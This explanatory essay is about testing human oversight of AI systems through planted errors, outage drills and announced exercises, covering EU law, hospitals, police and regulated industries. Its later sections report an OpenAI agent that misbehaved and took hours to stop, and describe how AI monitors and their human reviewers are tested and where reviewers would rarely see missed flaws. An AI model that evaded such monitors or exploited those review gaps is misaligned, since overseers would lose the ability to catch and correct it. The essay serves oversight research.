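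The duty is also hard to enforce. Proving that an overseer relied too much on a machine usually requires knowing what the right decision would have been, which Laux and Ruschemeier note is often unclear. Planted errors avoid this problem because the organisers know the right answer. They can't prove that bias affected an earlier real decision, but they can show that a hospital's safeguards don't work. A piece in The Parliament Magazine called for the law to require randomised trials of human oversight before a high-risk system could go into use, but Article 14 contains no such requirement.

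The EDPS goes further than the Act in recommendations it presents as practical advice, not legal interpretation. It says overseers need a way to intervene, enough information to judge a decision, the authority to override it, and the intention to do the job properly. It also recommends that employers give overseers enough time, train them on examples of the system's failures, and have outsiders audit how much overseers depend on the system.

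One such audit found that Spanish police followed an algorithm's assessment of the risk of domestic violence in 95 percent of cases. This figure alone can't show over-reliance, because officers should agree with a good algorithm most of the time. Testing whether officers catch a planted error would be more informative, but planting one in a live case could leave someone unprotected. Officers could review altered versions of old cases instead.

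EDPS also recommends "awareness checkpoints", short tasks during ordinary work that may include simulated anomalies, and mentions the fake weapons in airport X-ray images as a related technique. This comes close to an official endorsement of reliance drills. But EDPS doesn't want employers to use overseers as scapegoats. If a controller misses an alert, EDPS would first ask why the system produced so many alerts and whether the procedures helped. A hospital could likewise respond to a missed drill by checking how many drafts the doctor had to read that hour.

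Another of its suggestions, which needs no deception, is for overseers to record their own decision before they see the AI's. If a doctor writes down the right diagnosis and then changes it to match a wrong one from the AI, the hospital has direct evidence of over-reliance as Hunter and colleagues define it. The method would take too long for 40 emails a day, and it may make people think harder than usual, but it would suit a small sample of important decisions.

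### What a warning spoils in an outage

A ward warned of an outage exercise can print its lists beforehand, but a few days' notice will do much less to restore a skill that people have lost over months.

Some evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a study that Gan and Gan discuss, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of procedures before several centres introduced AI to help find them, and in 22.4 percent of procedures done without AI afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' effort may have contributed to the drop.

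In Gan and Gan's model, a better tool can make an outage worse. They simulate organisations that decide how much practice to pay for. With the least informative checking system, people and machine together catch 86.8 percent of errors, and people alone catch 75.0 percent when the system first fails. With the most informative system, they catch 99.3 percent together, but the organisation no longer pays for routine practice, and people alone catch only 21.5 percent when the system first fails. The numbers depend on invented costs, but the mechanism is believable.

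Regulators in other industries use open, scheduled requirements to maintain such skills. An American reactor operator has to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to keep an active licence, and takes an operating test every year. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. People can prepare for these checks, and the checks are partly meant to encourage this because preparing gives them practice.

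An outage exercise can put the people who depend on the service at risk. If a hospital turned off a working AI detector to test how well its doctors manage without it, some patients might leave with an adenoma that the AI would have found. The hospital can test that skill safely with recorded procedures and use the live exercise to check things like phone numbers and paper forms. Even then, patients may wait longer, and other departments may have to take some of them.

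### When the system slows down or a check stops

Staff who know a slowdown is coming can agree beforehand how long to wait before working without the AI. If they do, the exercise only tests whether they keep to that limit.

Some partial failures give no visible sign. Gan and Gan point out that software can compile into a working program even when the automated scanner that should check it has failed to analyse it. The programmers can carry on without the protection they think they have. Warning staff would spoil a test of this kind of failure, much as it spoils a test with wrong answers, because the organisation wants to know whether anyone notices.

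But stopping a problem can take longer than noticing it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which an AI agent misbehaved. The company's monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to review it 3 minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. An announced exercise that began with the alarm could have examined most of the delay.

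A slowdown can harm outsiders in less obvious ways than an outage. Staff who are tired of waiting may paste a patient's details into a public chatbot. Fake alarms can also delay the review of real ones. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that produces 5,000 alarms at a company whose staff review about 50 a week, which would take them nearly two years to clear. A company staging such a surge could avoid delaying real alarms by using a separate queue and temporary reviewers, though this would make the exercise less realistic.

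### Who a wrong answer can reach

Telling doctors which day or which kind of error to expect would ruin a test that uses deliberately wrong AI answers. The psychology experiments on deception suggest that a general warning that some drafts will be wrong on purpose probably wouldn't ruin it.

An altered draft saved in the medical record could mislead another doctor months later. The drill could also teach the AI system to make the planted mistakes if doctors approve altered drafts and nobody removes them from the training data. Mitchell and colleagues describe how companies use people's approval of AI output as a signal for further training.

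Drills are riskier with AI agents, which can act as well as advise. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that a small error in an agent's reasoning can change data or permissions, or start a process that nobody can reverse. An organisation could limit the danger by planting the error only in a plan that waits for human approval. Software outside the agent would then have to block the plan if the person approves it, as the hospital blocks the altered email.

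### How organisations announce such exercises

No organisation seems to have published its own announcement of an AI failure exercise for staff in 2025 or 2026. Some may run them privately, but there is no public record of how much notice they give or what they tell people afterwards. Writers in this period mostly recommended open exercises.

In *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, published in The Regulatory Review, technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas proposes that a team regularly reconstruct one recent case that AI influenced. Within perhaps 72 hours, the team would have to produce the information the system received, its answer, any human edits, the version of the system in use and the name of the person responsible. An inspector could request a case without notice and without deceiving anyone. This would reveal missing records but not whether the reviewer was paying attention,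 since a doctor who approved a wrong draft after two seconds might still have complete records.

*Overreliance on AI*, from ThinkTech, recommends holding quarterly meetings about cases the AI got wrong and having staff work without AI one day a month or on a share of all cases. Staff would know the day in advance, so the exercise would do more to maintain their skills than to test their readiness. In *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools*, Zeltser is sceptical of training that only tells people to be careful. He compares it to security training that told employees to be suspicious of links and attachments they needed for their work. He would rely more on technical controls and clear rules for when to ask someone else.

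AI companies have started to use planted errors to test their monitoring software. Apollo Research, a company that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous behaviour, has inserted failures into records of real AI agents' work to see whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors catch them. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo say no comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors has been run or made public. They want companies to measure the share of planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the reviewers. American regulators already require something similar of clinical laboratories, which must test samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory doesn't.

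A combined score would be a poor measure of the staff, however. At Anthropic, the monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and staff review roughly 50 of them. The reviewers will hardly ever see a planted flaw that the monitors miss, because they look only at flagged transcripts. To test them, the company would have to add flawed transcripts directly to the ones they review. At one a week, it would have 52 results after a year, enough to estimate the team's miss rate to within about 13 percentage points if the rate were around a third. Pistillo and colleagues add that even this test would probably overstate the reviewers' performance, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.
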